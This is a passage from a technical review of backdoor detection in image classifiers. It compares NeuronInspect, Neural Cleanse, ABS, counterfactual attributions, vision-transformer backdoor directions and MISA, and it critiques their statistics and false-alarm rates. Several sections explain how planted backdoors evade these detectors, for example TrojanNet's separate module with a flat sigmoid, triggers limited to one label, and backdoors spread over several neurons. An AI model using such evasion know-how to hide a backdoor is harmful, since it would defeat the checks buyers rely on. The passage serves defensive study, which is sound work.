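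On the YouTube Face network, which has 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues' search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. They reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early, then continuing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others.

Neural Cleanse's search can also mislead the defender. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which it found a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody had poisoned. Such patterns, called universal perturbations, can exist without a backdoor. In a classifier of small photographs, the reconstructed pattern for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a patch trigger of the kind it was designed to find.

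Wang and colleagues reported two other limits. Large triggers need large masks, which look like those of uninfected labels. On GTSRB, they failed to detect the backdoor when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. Each infected label also stands out less when there are many, and detection became very difficult with more than eight infected labels out of 43. The search still found the right trigger for each of those labels, so only the comparison between labels had failed. Someone who looked at the reconstructed patterns might still have noticed the triggers.

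Despite these problems, Neural Cleanse remains a standard check for new attacks. The tests in *Poison-then-Hide* include a version of Neural Cleanse with an added penalty for ragged masks, which serves much the same purpose as the roughness score in NeuronInspect.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

On MNIST, Huang and colleagues tried square triggers of four sizes, and NeuronInspect identified the target label each time. The index was 3.64 for a single pixel, 6.67 for a two-by-two square, 6.22 for three by three and 6.05 for four by four. For the clean network, it was 1.77, slightly below the threshold of 2.

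The GTSRB experiment used 20 infected networks, covering two trigger patterns in two corners at five sizes. Neural Cleanse was run on the same networks. The table groups the results by trigger size, with four networks in each row, and counts a result as exact if the detector flagged only the target label.

| Trigger size | Share of picture | NeuronInspect: exact | NeuronInspect: index | Neural Cleanse: exact | Neural Cleanse: index |
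|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 4 of 4 | 3.04–3.21 | 3 of 4 | 2.43–2.82 |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 4 of 4 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 | 2.59–2.97 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 4 of 4 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 | 2.11–2.88 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 4 of 4 | 3.67–3.80 | 0 of 4 | 1.77–2.44 |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 4 of 4 | 3.54–3.66 | 0 of 4 | 1.42–1.89 |
| Clean network | – | – | 1.34 | – | 1.42 |

NeuronInspect flagged only the target label in all 20 networks, and Neural Cleanse did so in 11. In the other nine, Neural Cleanse flagged the target and one wrong label in two networks, only wrong labels in two, and nothing in five.

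Nearly all of the difference comes from large triggers. With triggers up to 10 by 10 pixels, Neural Cleanse was exactly right in 11 of 12 cases and flagged an extra label in the other. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that a large trigger covers part of the sign and is hard to reconstruct, whereas a heatmap requires no reconstruction. Their comparison may still somewhat understate how well Neural Cleanse works. It failed at 12 by 12 pixels in their tests, while Wang and colleagues had trouble only beyond 14 by 14. The two groups used different triggers, and Wang and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the data. Neural Cleanse also performs poorly with unsuitable settings, which can put it at a disadvantage when people other than its developers run it.

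NeuronInspect is faster than Neural Cleanse because it needs one backward pass per label and picture, whereas Neural Cleanse repeats forward and backward passes until each label's mask stops improving. On one graphics card, NeuronInspect took 3.8 seconds for MNIST and 54 seconds for GTSRB, compared with 44 and 557 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Both methods take longer as the number of labels grows. At the GTSRB rate of about 1.3 seconds per label, NeuronInspect would take nearly half an hour on a network with 1,283 labels, even if the pictures were no larger.

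Huang and colleagues also tried several triggers for the same target label, using identical squares in different places. Both detectors found the target, but as the number of triggers increased, the index fell sharply for Neural Cleanse and stayed fairly high for NeuronInspect.

In another test, the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole picture, with a reported transparency of 10%. NeuronInspect flagged the correct label with an index of 2.24, while Neural Cleanse missed it with an index of 1.44. NeuronInspect's success is surprising because a trigger that covers the whole picture isn't small or compact, which leaves little reason to expect a low total or a smooth patch in the heatmap. The network may have relied on only part of the pattern, or the persistence score may have made the difference. The result could also be luck, since the test used a single network and the index was just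 above the threshold.

Huang and colleagues probably swapped two numbers when reporting the sizes of their datasets. They list 50,000 training and 35,288 test pictures for MNIST, and 10,000 training and 12,630 test pictures for GTSRB. Wang and colleagues list 50,000 and 10,000 for MNIST, and 35,288 and 12,630 for GTSRB. If this is only a misprint, it doesn't affect the results, but it could mislead anyone who tries to repeat the experiments.

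A more important limitation is that all 20 traffic-sign networks in the main comparison had the same target, label 20, and all four infected digit networks had label 5. Some labels may naturally have smaller or steadier heatmaps than others. If label 20 is one of them, a backdoor would need to lower its score only slightly to make it stand out. The clean network had no outliers, so label 20 wasn't extreme there, but it could still have been near the low end. Repeating the test with a different target for each network would show whether the results depend on the choice of label.

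### What each score contributes

Huang and colleagues tested the three scores separately on an infected GTSRB network with target label 20. They also compared heatmaps using two alternatives to XOR: mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, and structural similarity, which compares local brightness and patterns.

| Scores used | Anomaly index | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
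| All three | 4.03 | 20 |
| L1 norm only | 1.73 | none |
| Roughness only | 1.36 | none |
| Persistence only | 2.90 | 20, 26, 12 |
| Mean squared error in place of XOR | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
| Structural similarity in place of XOR | 1.79 | none |

*NeuronInspect* states elsewhere that each score can usually find the target by itself, with occasional false alarms. This experiment doesn't support that claim. Two of the scores found nothing, and the third flagged two wrong labels along with the right one. The weak result for the L1 norm isn't surprising, since it is unclear why a backdoor should reduce the total.

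The combination can still work better than any of its parts. Adding the scores makes the target stand out more if it is somewhat low on all three, while each of the other labels is low on one by chance and normal or high on the rest. If the three scores varied independently and had equal spread after weighting, indices of 1.73, 1.36 and 2.90 would combine to $(1.73 + 1.36 + 2.90)/\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5. The best possible weights would raise this to about 3.6. The reported 4.03 is a little higher, possibly by chance, because the MAD of 43 scores is an imprecise estimate.

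It could also be due to how Huang and colleagues chose the weights, which they don't explain. The persistence score counts pixels and the others add up gradients, so some weighting is necessary to make them comparable, and the right weights could differ between datasets. If they adjusted the weights until the infected networks stood out, the results would overstate how well the method works on a new model. Someone who buys a medical image classifier, for example, would have no infected copy to adjust the weights on. They would also have to choose the threshold for the persistence maps and the number of clean pictures. Settings tuned only on clean models might avoid false alarms but still miss backdoors.

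The dependence on XOR is also a concern. Mean squared error and structural similarity are also reasonable ways to measure whether heatmaps stay the same, but one added a false label and the other missed the backdoor. The choice of measure should matter less if target heatmaps were strikingly persistent.

### How often a clean model would raise an alarm

A detector that flags every model would find all the infected ones, so a detector's results on clean models matter as much as its results on infected ones. Huang and colleagues report one clean network for each dataset, and their detector flagged neither. Two networks are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Even if the detector flagged 78% of clean networks, two would both pass about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need to test 59 clean networks with no false alarms. At about the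 same time, *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) tested a different detector on thousands of networks, including ones trained on MNIST and GTSRB. This detector feeds a few specially computed patterns to a network and uses its outputs to classify it as clean or infected.

In the absence of such a test, the threshold itself gives some idea of the risk. Wang and colleagues justify a threshold of 2 by noting that a value beyond it has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, if the scores are normally distributed. But this applies to one label at a time, and the defender checks all of them. Suppose the scores of a clean model are independent and normally distributed. The chance that a given label is more than two standard deviations below the median is about 2.3%. For 43 labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is

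$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{43} \approx 0.63.$$

A defender would therefore reject about 63% of clean traffic-sign classifiers and 21% of clean classifiers with ten labels. With 1,283 labels, a false alarm is practically certain, and the defender would flag about 29 labels on average.

This calculation assumes the scaled index. Huang and colleagues define the index without the factor of 1.4826 but then apply the threshold to a "normalized" index, so it is unclear which version they used. If they used the unscaled one, an index of 2 is only 1.35 standard deviations from the median, and the chance of a false alarm with 43 labels rises to 98%.

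Real scores need not be normal or independent, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. On the infected YouTube Face network, Wang and colleagues found 23 false labels besides the true target, close to the 29 expected by chance, but the clean version of that network had none. In *NeuronInspect*, the clean traffic-sign network's lowest score was within 1.34 standard deviations of the median, which would happen only about 2% of the time with 43 independent normal scores. The scores may have had fewer extreme low values than a normal distribution, or this network may have been atypical.

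Later researchers have had trouble with the same threshold. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that an index threshold of 2 in Neural Cleanse sometimes led to very high false-positive rates. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses a threshold of 7 for a related method that reconstructs a trigger for every pair of original and target labels. With ten labels, there are 90 such pairs, and about two would exceed a threshold of 2 by chance.

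Raising the threshold to 3 would have made NeuronInspect miss only the translucent trigger in these experiments, and the calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 6% for 43 labels at that threshold. The lowest index was 3.04 among the 20 infected traffic-sign networks in the main comparison and 3.64 on MNIST. Neural Cleanse would have missed all 20 traffic-sign backdoors, since its highest index was 2.97. But a threshold chosen after seeing the results will tend to look better than it is, and 3.04 is so close to 3 that NeuronInspect could miss a network whose backdoor is slightly harder to detect.

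## Searching neuron by neuron for the backdoor

NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse can both miss a backdoor that sits in a separate module. Tang and colleagues infected GTSRB classifiers with three attacks and ran both detectors on them, using a threshold of 2 for the anomaly index. Both detectors flagged BadNets and Trojaning Attack, but the index for TrojanNet, which uses a separate module, was close to that of a clean model. For the two older attacks, the pattern that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the infected label was much smaller than a clean label's, even where it didn't fully match the real trigger. For TrojanNet, the pattern was about as large as a clean label's.

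Part of this result may be due to the set-up, since only TrojanNet had a trigger for every label, so no label would stand out in an outlier test. But the size of the reconstructed patterns suggests that the search itself also failed.

### Why gradients miss TrojanNet

Tang and colleagues explain the failure with the switch equation, $y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1-h(x))$. The malicious part is $g(x)h(x)$, and its gradient has two terms:

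$$\frac{\partial (gh)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,h(x) + \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,g(x).$$

Training the module on noise keeps $h$ near 0 on clean pictures, which removes the first term. Tang and colleagues consider this important because a large $\partial g/\partial x$ could otherwise expose the backdoor. But if the malicious answer is always "speed limit" with probability 1, $g$ is constant, so the first term is 0 anyway and only the second term, the slope of the switch, matters.

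If $h$ were exactly 0 and smooth, its slope would also be 0, because 0 is the lowest value it can take. In practice $h$ is only close to 0, and a function can have a tiny value and still be steep. Tang and colleagues found experimentally that training on noise greatly reduced the gradient from the module, but they did not prove that it must.

The module's design makes the finding plausible. Its output neurons use the sigmoid function, whose slope is $s(1-s)$ when its output is $s$. If the sum entering a neuron is 0, the output is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. If the sum is −10, the output and the slope are both about 0.000045, so the slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at 0. Any gradient from a label back through the module to its sixteen pixels is multiplied by this slope. Only very large weights in the module's earlier layers could make up for such a small slope.

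Neural Cleanse moves away from the clean picture during its search, but it still needs a gradient to follow. The module's training noise included black-and-white codes that aren't triggers, so the module should also output a value near 0 for a half-correct code. The search therefore has little indication that it is approaching a trigger. It probably settles on a pattern that changes the original classifier's prediction without using the module, and that pattern would be about as large as the one found for a clean label.

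### The detector that Tang and colleagues propose

Alongside their attack, Tang and colleagues sketch a detector that examines hidden neurons one at a time. They reason that because a small trigger can activate the neurons behind a backdoor, the pattern that most activates such a neuron should be much smaller than the one for a normal neuron.

Finding an input that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible is called activation maximization. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, with activation $f_l^n(x)$, the defender starts from a blank picture, in which every pixel is 0, and adjusts the pixels to reduce

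$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma|x| - |f_l^n(x)|^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.01.$$

The first term penalises large patterns by adding up the absolute values of their pixels. The second rewards a strong activation. The network's weights stay fixed. The defender repeats the search for every neuron in the chosen layers and flags as suspicious any neuron whose pattern is unusually small.

Suppose a toy neuron has three input pixels, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.02, and a bias of 0.1. On a blank picture, its activation $f$ is 0.1. Slightly raising a pixel with weight $w$ improves the second term at a rate of $2fw$ and worsens the first at a rate of 0.01. The net rate of gain is 2 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.19 for the first pixel and 0.09 for the second. It is negative for the third, so that pixel stays at 0. With a step size of 0.5, the first two pixels rise to 0.095 and 0.045.

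| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 1.08 |

In the third step, the pixel with almost no influence also begins to brighten. The reward grows with the square of the activation and the penalty only in proportion to brightness, so the penalty matters less and less as the search continues. For this neuron the loss has no minimum, because making the pattern brighter always reduces it. If the defender limits pixels to values between 0 and 1, all three pixels end up at 1. The measured size therefore depends on when the defender stops and what limit they set, and Tang and colleagues specify neither. A sigmoid neuron avoids this problem because its activation can't exceed 1, which caps the reward.

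The paper demonstrates the detector with a single picture, the pattern for one neuron from TrojanNet, which correctly showed where the trigger goes. It doesn't show the pattern for a clean neuron, give a size below which a pattern counts as suspicious, or report detection or false-alarm rates. It leaves further work on the method for the future.

### Do small patterns identify trigger neurons?

The points below are inferences about how the detector would perform, based on the published designs of TrojanNet and the traffic-sign classifier rather than on test results.

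The module receives only sixteen pixels, so changing any other pixel has no effect on its neurons. Their patterns can't be larger than the patch, and would be just as small if the module's weights were random. Their small size results from how the module is connected, so the demonstration doesn't show that the search can recognise a neuron trained to detect a trigger. A defender who can select the module's neurons for testing could also see that they connect to a single patch.

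Neurons in the early layers of a clean classifier also respond to small groups of pixels. The traffic-sign network that Tang and colleagues used has six convolutional layers with three-by-three-pixel filters. A neuron in the first layer depends on only 9 pixel positions, fewer than the trigger covers. This number rises to 25, 100, 196 and 576 in the next four layers, and a neuron in the sixth can depend on the whole picture. A single size limit for all layers would therefore flag the entire first layer. Comparing neurons within a layer would avoid this, but all eight neurons in each of the module's hidden layers connect to the same sixteen pixels, so none of them would necessarily stand out.

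Tang and colleagues also give a version of the loss that sums the activations of a set of neurons, such as those in one filter. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere in the picture, so if the sum includes every position, the pattern that maximizes it repeats across the whole picture, even if the filter detects a small trigger.

Starting the search from a blank picture causes another problem. The gradient of $|f|^2$ is $2f$ times the gradient of $f$, so it is 0 whenever the neuron's activation $f$ is 0. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on the blank picture, the search never moves and the neuron's pattern stays blank. The pattern then has size 0, which would make the neuron look like the most suspicious one in the network. Many neurons in a clean network could output 0 on a blank picture.

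TrojanNet's output neurons would probably stop the search as well. Suppose one of them outputs 0.0001 on a blank patch. The slope of its sigmoid is also about 0.0001, so the reward for changing a pixel is about 0.00000002 times the pixel's influence on the sum entering the sigmoid. That influence would have to exceed 500,000 to outweigh the penalty of 0.01. The same silence that hides the module from NeuronInspect would thus hide these neurons from the new detector. The neuron in the demonstration was presumably a hidden one that was active on a blank picture. (The text of the paper gives the module's activation function as sigmoid, while its table of layers lists ReLU for the hidden ones, so it is unclear how often a hidden neuron would output 0.)

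The idea is more promising for a poisoned network with a small trigger. A neuron in the sixth layer can respond to the whole picture, so it would be odd if its strongest pattern covered only sixteen pixels in a corner. The sticker neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their BadNets would be natural candidates for such a small pattern. But a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses or a faint pattern over the whole picture should give a large pattern. Searching neuron by neuron would also take longer than searching once per label. The traffic-sign classifier would need 960 searches instead of 43, one for each of its 448 filters and each of the 512 neurons in its first fully connected layer.

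### Setting a neuron's activation directly

Tang and colleagues write that existing detectors usually ignore hidden neurons, but *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), published a year earlier, relies on them. It sets a neuron's activation to a chosen value instead of looking for a picture that produces it. The name stands for "artificial brain stimulation", after the medical technique of applying a current to part of the brain and observing the effect. Liu also led the work on Trojaning Attack.

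The defender runs a clean picture through the network up to a certain layer, changes one neuron's activation, and computes the remaining layers as usual. Suppose a stop sign gives logits of 6 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and a neuron in the last hidden layer has an activation of 0 and weights of 1.5 towards "speed limit" and −0.5 towards "stop". Setting the activation to 4 raises the "speed limit" logit to 8 and lowers the "stop" logit to 4. In earlier layers, the effect may rise and fall less regularly, so ABS tries a range of values. A neuron becomes a suspect if some activation value strongly raises the same label's logit for any picture.

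Clean networks also contain such neurons. One that detects a distinctive feature, such as a wing, may raise the score for "airplane" on any picture. In the second step of ABS, the defender therefore searches for a trigger that activates the suspect neuron. The defender judges the model infected only if the trigger consistently makes it classify pictures with other labels as the suspected target.

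Knowing which neuron to activate helps ABS find the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which searches without this knowledge, was run on an infected network whose trigger was a yellow rectangle and whose target was "airplane". Depending on its random starting point, it found a pattern close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and something like a wing in the other 40%. ABS can also look for triggers that have no fixed pattern of pixels, such as an Instagram filter that changes the colours and contrast of the whole photograph.

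Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 infected and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six datasets. With only one clean picture per label, it detected more than 90% of infected models in most settings, and often all of them. Neural Cleanse needed more data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it found about 67% of backdoors whose triggers covered 6% of the picture when it had all 50,000 training pictures, but only 20% when it had one per label. Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, though this doesn't prove that anyone had planted a backdoor in it.

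The first step of ABS avoids the problem of inactive neurons. If a defender included TrojanNet's module in the scan and set one of its output neurons to 1, the model would assign the infected label to almost any picture. The second step might still fail, because the search for a trigger has to pass through the module's nearly flat sigmoid. Liu and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind.

The main assumptions of ABS are that the trigger works on pictures of any label and that raising a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. If the backdoor needs two neurons together, the defender would have to test pairs, and 960 neurons form 460,320 of them. This is a weakness because an attacker who trains the network could try to spread the backdoor over several neurons. A backdoor that is inactive during the scan, such as BadBone, can also escape ABS.

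### Maximizing activation without any clean pictures

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* uses activation maximization in a way that avoids measuring the size of each neuron's pattern. (It uses "TrojanNet" for any infected network, not for the attack by Tang and colleagues.) The defender needs only the weights. They start from a picture of random noise, stamp it with a pattern $\delta$ through a mask $m$, and adjust both to maximise

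$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(\hat{x}) - \lambda\|m\|_1, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the stamped picture and $r_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the penultimate layer, just before the part of the network that assigns labels. The search also adjusts the weights $w_i$, so the defender doesn't have to choose a neuron. For any picture, the sum is largest if the most active neuron gets all the weight.

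The defender then compares each label's logit before and after the change and averages the increase over many starting pictures. If one label rises far more than the rest, it is probably the target. Unlike the size of a pattern alone, this comparison links the neuron's response to the attacker's goal. The resulting patterns often resembled the trigger in infected networks, though sometimes in a different place or colour, and looked like noise in clean ones.

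The tests used 1,000 starting pictures on 10 infected and 10 clean networks. The detector had an AUC of 0.99, even when it started from noise. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 10 networks of each kind there are only 100 pairs, and 0.99 means the clean network scored higher in one of them.

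Weaker backdoors were harder to find. When poisoned pictures made up 10% of the data, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and the AUC was 0.99. At 1%, the attack succeeded 82% of the time and the AUC was 0.94. At 0.5%, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time and the AUC fell to 0.70. An attacker might accept that success rate if the trigger only has to work once. On clean-label attacks, the AUC was 0.92 across 40 networks, half of them infected.

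The same paper presents a second detector for defenders with a few clean pictures per label. For each label, it computes one pattern that works on many pictures and a separate pattern for each picture. In an infected network, both kinds of pattern should use the backdoor when the label is the target, and therefore produce similar activations in the penultimate layer. This detector correctly classified 82 of 85 infected networks and 84 of 85 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse correctly classified 48 and 54. Neural Cleanse also raised false alarms on 9 of the 30 clean traffic-sign networks, too many for practical use.

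Neither detector seems suited to finding the module that Tang and colleagues add. The module's path to the output bypasses the classifier's penultimate layer, so maximizing the activations in that layer would not involve the module.

Searches that start from noise can also produce patterns that change the output but don't resemble any plausible trigger. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) narrows the search by using the suspect classifier to guide a diffusion model, a type of image generator, toward candidate triggers. This method too needs no clean data. Its accuracy was up to 7.1% higher than that of other methods on BackdoorBench, a public collection of infected models.

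### Ghost neurons and wrong labels

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) combines heatmap methods with the stimulation used in ABS. An attribution measures how much a neuron contributes to a label's score. A counterfactual attribution does this for a label the network didn't choose, such as "speed limit" for a photograph of a stop sign. NeuronInspect also examines wrong labels, but it measures the contributions of pixels instead of neurons.

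The defender computes these attributions for the penultimate layer on a few clean pictures and ranks the neurons for each possible target. Neurons that consistently push the network towards the same wrong label are "ghost neurons", because they suggest a trigger that isn't in the picture. The defender then raises the activations of the top-ranked neurons, a few at a time, to twice the highest value found in the layer and measures the network's accuracy. Accuracy should collapse almost at once if a handful of neurons carry the backdoor, and fall more gradually in a clean network.

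This method depends on the trigger neurons being slightly active without the trigger. Sikka and colleagues found that these neurons also respond to normal features of the target label, and their heatmaps show one reacting to both the trigger and other parts of the pictures. These neurons differ from the idle ones that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed in *Fine-Pruning*. Sikka and colleagues tried two attribution methods, one of which multiplies a gradient by the neuron's activation, so a completely inactive neuron would get an attribution of 0 and a low rank.

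A second neural network uses the accuracy curves for all labels to make the final decision on whether a model is infected. It has to learn from many models already known to be infected or clean. Sikka and colleagues used 80% of the models in each collection for training, 10% for adjusting settings and 10% for testing. The table gives the AUC for their method and two others. Cassandra looks for patterns that fool a network on many pictures at once.

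| Collection | Models | Ghost neurons | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The abstract claims consistent gains of 10% over the best existing methods, but the gain was that large only in round 2. On the digits, Cassandra did slightly better, and in rounds 1 and 3 the difference was one point, less than the variation between repeated runs. Round 2 was harder than round 1 because it had 23 network designs instead of three, up to 25 labels instead of five, and triggers that were image filters as well as coloured shapes.

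In further tests on round 2, the method detected coloured shapes (AUC 0.83) better than filters, which affect the whole picture (0.65). The AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every label, 0.63 when it worked on two and 0.55 when it worked on only one. An attacker who needs only stop signs to be misread could therefore avoid detection almost completely by limiting the trigger to them. All the infected models came from poisoned data, although Sikka and colleagues describe their method as independent of how the attacker inserts the backdoor and mention added modules. A module that bypasses the penultimate layer would not appear in the ranking.

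### Heatmaps of maximized pictures

Activation maximization can also produce better pictures for computing heatmaps. In the 2023 conference paper *TrojanInterpret*, Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues found only slight differences between the heatmaps of clean and infected models on ordinary pictures. To enlarge these differences, they altered the pictures to maximize or minimize a network's output and then added random triggers, since the defender doesn't know the real one. They computed heatmaps for these pictures, made histograms of the strongest values, and trained a classifier to recognize infected models from the histograms.

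Pilipenko and colleagues used models from a 2022 competition whose organisers had deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect. Half the models were infected, some with a small patch as the trigger and some with a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. The average accuracy was 96% and the AUC was 0.84 for blended triggers, but for patches they were 62% and 0.57, close to guessing. They suggest that a patch covers too little of the picture to affect the overall statistics. A histogram also discards the position of each value, so it can't show that the strong values form a compact area, which is the sign NeuronInspect uses.

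The results for blended triggers are hard to reconcile. If half of the tested models are infected, a detector with an accuracy of 96% must have an AUC of at least 0.92, so at least one of the figures is wrong or comes from a different set of models. The classifier also needs a large collection of labelled models, as does the one built by Sikka and colleagues. *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* takes a related approach, using optimised activations as a signature for each model.

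### Directions in vision transformers

Searching neuron by neuron makes less sense in a vision transformer. Its layers pass along a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A feature such as a trigger often corresponds to a particular combination of the numbers, called a direction, rather than to a single number.

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of infected models from BackdoorBench that corresponds to the backdoor. They ran pairs of pictures through each model, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. Adding this average to the activations of clean pictures made the models give the target label 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered pictures raised the share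 labelled correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%.

They then changed the weights so that no layer could add anything along the direction. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, each relevant weight matrix becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}W.$$

For example, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would add (1, 2). The part along the direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the new weights subtract 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and the layer adds (−0.32, 0.24) instead. Across 33 models, removing the direction lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method failed mainly for a blended trigger on one dataset.

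Removing a single direction changes the model's behaviour, which is strong evidence that this direction controls these backdoors. But computing the direction requires the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have, and Karayalçin and colleagues don't present the method as a defence.

They also tried a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The last layer of a vision transformer has a direction for each label, and the model outputs the label whose direction best matches the final activations. A backdoor might leave weights in the early layers that point towards the target label's direction. For each label, the detector counts the early-layer weights whose match with that label's direction exceeds a set threshold. It flags the label with the highest count if that count exceeds the second-highest by more than three standard deviations of the other labels' counts.

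Checking a model takes about a minute. The detector easily found two attacks with subtle triggers, one that warps the picture slightly and one that reduces its range of colours. A third subtle attack was borderline, and the detector didn't work at all on patch triggers such as those of Trojaning Attack. Neural Cleanse has nearly the opposite strengths and works best on small patches. The result also depends on the threshold and on how many layers the defender includes. Many combinations worked for the warping attack and fewer for the borderline one, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which to choose. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls the training could avoid the detector fairly easily.

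## How interpretation-based detectors fare in independent tests

If heatmaps often fail to show a trigger that is in the picture, there is less reason to trust NeuronInspect, which looks for traces of the trigger in heatmaps of clean pictures. Infected models are useful for testing heatmaps because the tester knows which pixels changed the label, whereas nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relies on to recognize an ordinary stop sign.

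### Do heatmaps point at the trigger?

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven explanation methods on 36 ImageNet classifiers that they had infected through data poisoning. Half had one target label and a grey square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The other half had eight target labels, each with its own trigger, and these triggers differed in colour, shape or texture. Some models learned the trigger in the bottom right corner and others at random positions.

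Four of the methods use gradients. Backpropagation maps the plain gradient of each pixel. Guided backpropagation also discards negative values during the backward pass, much as NeuronInspect does. Grad-CAM finds the regions of the last convolutional layer that support a label and enlarges them to the size of the picture, which makes its heatmaps coarse. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

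The other three methods change parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. Occlusion moves a window across the picture, and feature ablation changes fixed groups of pixels. LIME tries many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results.

For each triggered picture, Lin and colleagues drew the smallest box that contained everything the heatmap highlighted. Their first measure, overlap, is the area shared by the box and the trigger divided by the total area they cover together. If a 40-by-40 box contains a 20-by-20 trigger, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25. For the second, they replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original picture and counted how often this restored the correct label. The third is the share of pixels that still differed from the original after this repair.

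The table averages their results for the first two measures over the 18 models with eight triggers.

| Method | Overlap with trigger | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.44 | 82% |
| LIME | 0.34 | 97% |

LIME corrected the most labels, although its overlap with the trigger was among the lowest. Its boxes tended to contain the whole trigger and much of the surrounding picture. In one model it corrected every label with an overlap of only 0.17, so its box was nearly six times as large as the trigger. When the trigger measured 60 by 60 pixels, however, LIME corrected only 60% to 81% of labels. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger is therefore too generous for large triggers.

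Of the methods in the table, guided backpropagation is the closest match to NeuronInspect's heatmaps. It led to the correct label least often, even with the trigger in the picture. NeuronInspect could still work, because it needs only a difference between labels, not a precise outline of the trigger. But the result suggests that the signal would be weak on clean pictures.

Some heatmaps missed the trigger. In one example, the infected model classified a photograph of a harvester with a yellow square on it as a tench, a kind of fish, and the heatmap highlighted the hay instead of the square. In other cases the heatmap was nearly right but the repair still failed. On one network design, backpropagation highlighted only the edges of large triggers, and the remaining pixels kept the backdoor active. The share of corrected labels therefore depends partly on the quality of the heatmap and partly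 on how much of the trigger the backdoor needs.

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much a heatmap changes when the trigger appears. They used Grad-CAM to compute heatmaps for 100 pictures, with and without the trigger, on a clean model and an infected one. They then averaged the difference between the two heatmaps over all pixels.

| Heatmap for | Clean model | Infected model |
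|---|---|---|
| Original label | 0.08% | 0.63% |
| Target label | 0.12% | 8.52% |

In the infected model, the trigger changed the target label's heatmap about 70 times as much as it did in the clean model, though this result apparently comes from a single pair of models. A buyer couldn't check a model this way before using it, because computing the difference requires the trigger.

### Checking incoming pictures with heatmaps

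A defender who monitors a model in use may unknowingly receive pictures that contain the trigger. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for this situation that requires the model's weights and a small set of clean pictures.

Suppose the model labels a stop sign that has a sticker on it as "speed limit". MISA computes how much each pixel contributed to that label. An anomaly detector, trained only on the attributions of clean pictures, decides whether the pattern looks unusual. If it does, MISA cuts out the pixels whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the average and pastes them into 100 clean pictures with other labels. If the model now labels at least half of these pictures "speed limit", MISA reports a trigger. If MISA finds no trigger using the pixels, it repeats the procedure with the activations of each hidden layer.

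Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on 409 infected models and report an AUC of 0.96. With the default settings, it detected about 97% of pictures whose trigger had a fixed pattern and position, and raised false alarms on 15.5% of clean pictures. When the triggers varied in both, it detected 98.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.8%. On traffic signs with fixed triggers, the false-alarm rate was 18.7%. MISA also made classification about 91 times slower.

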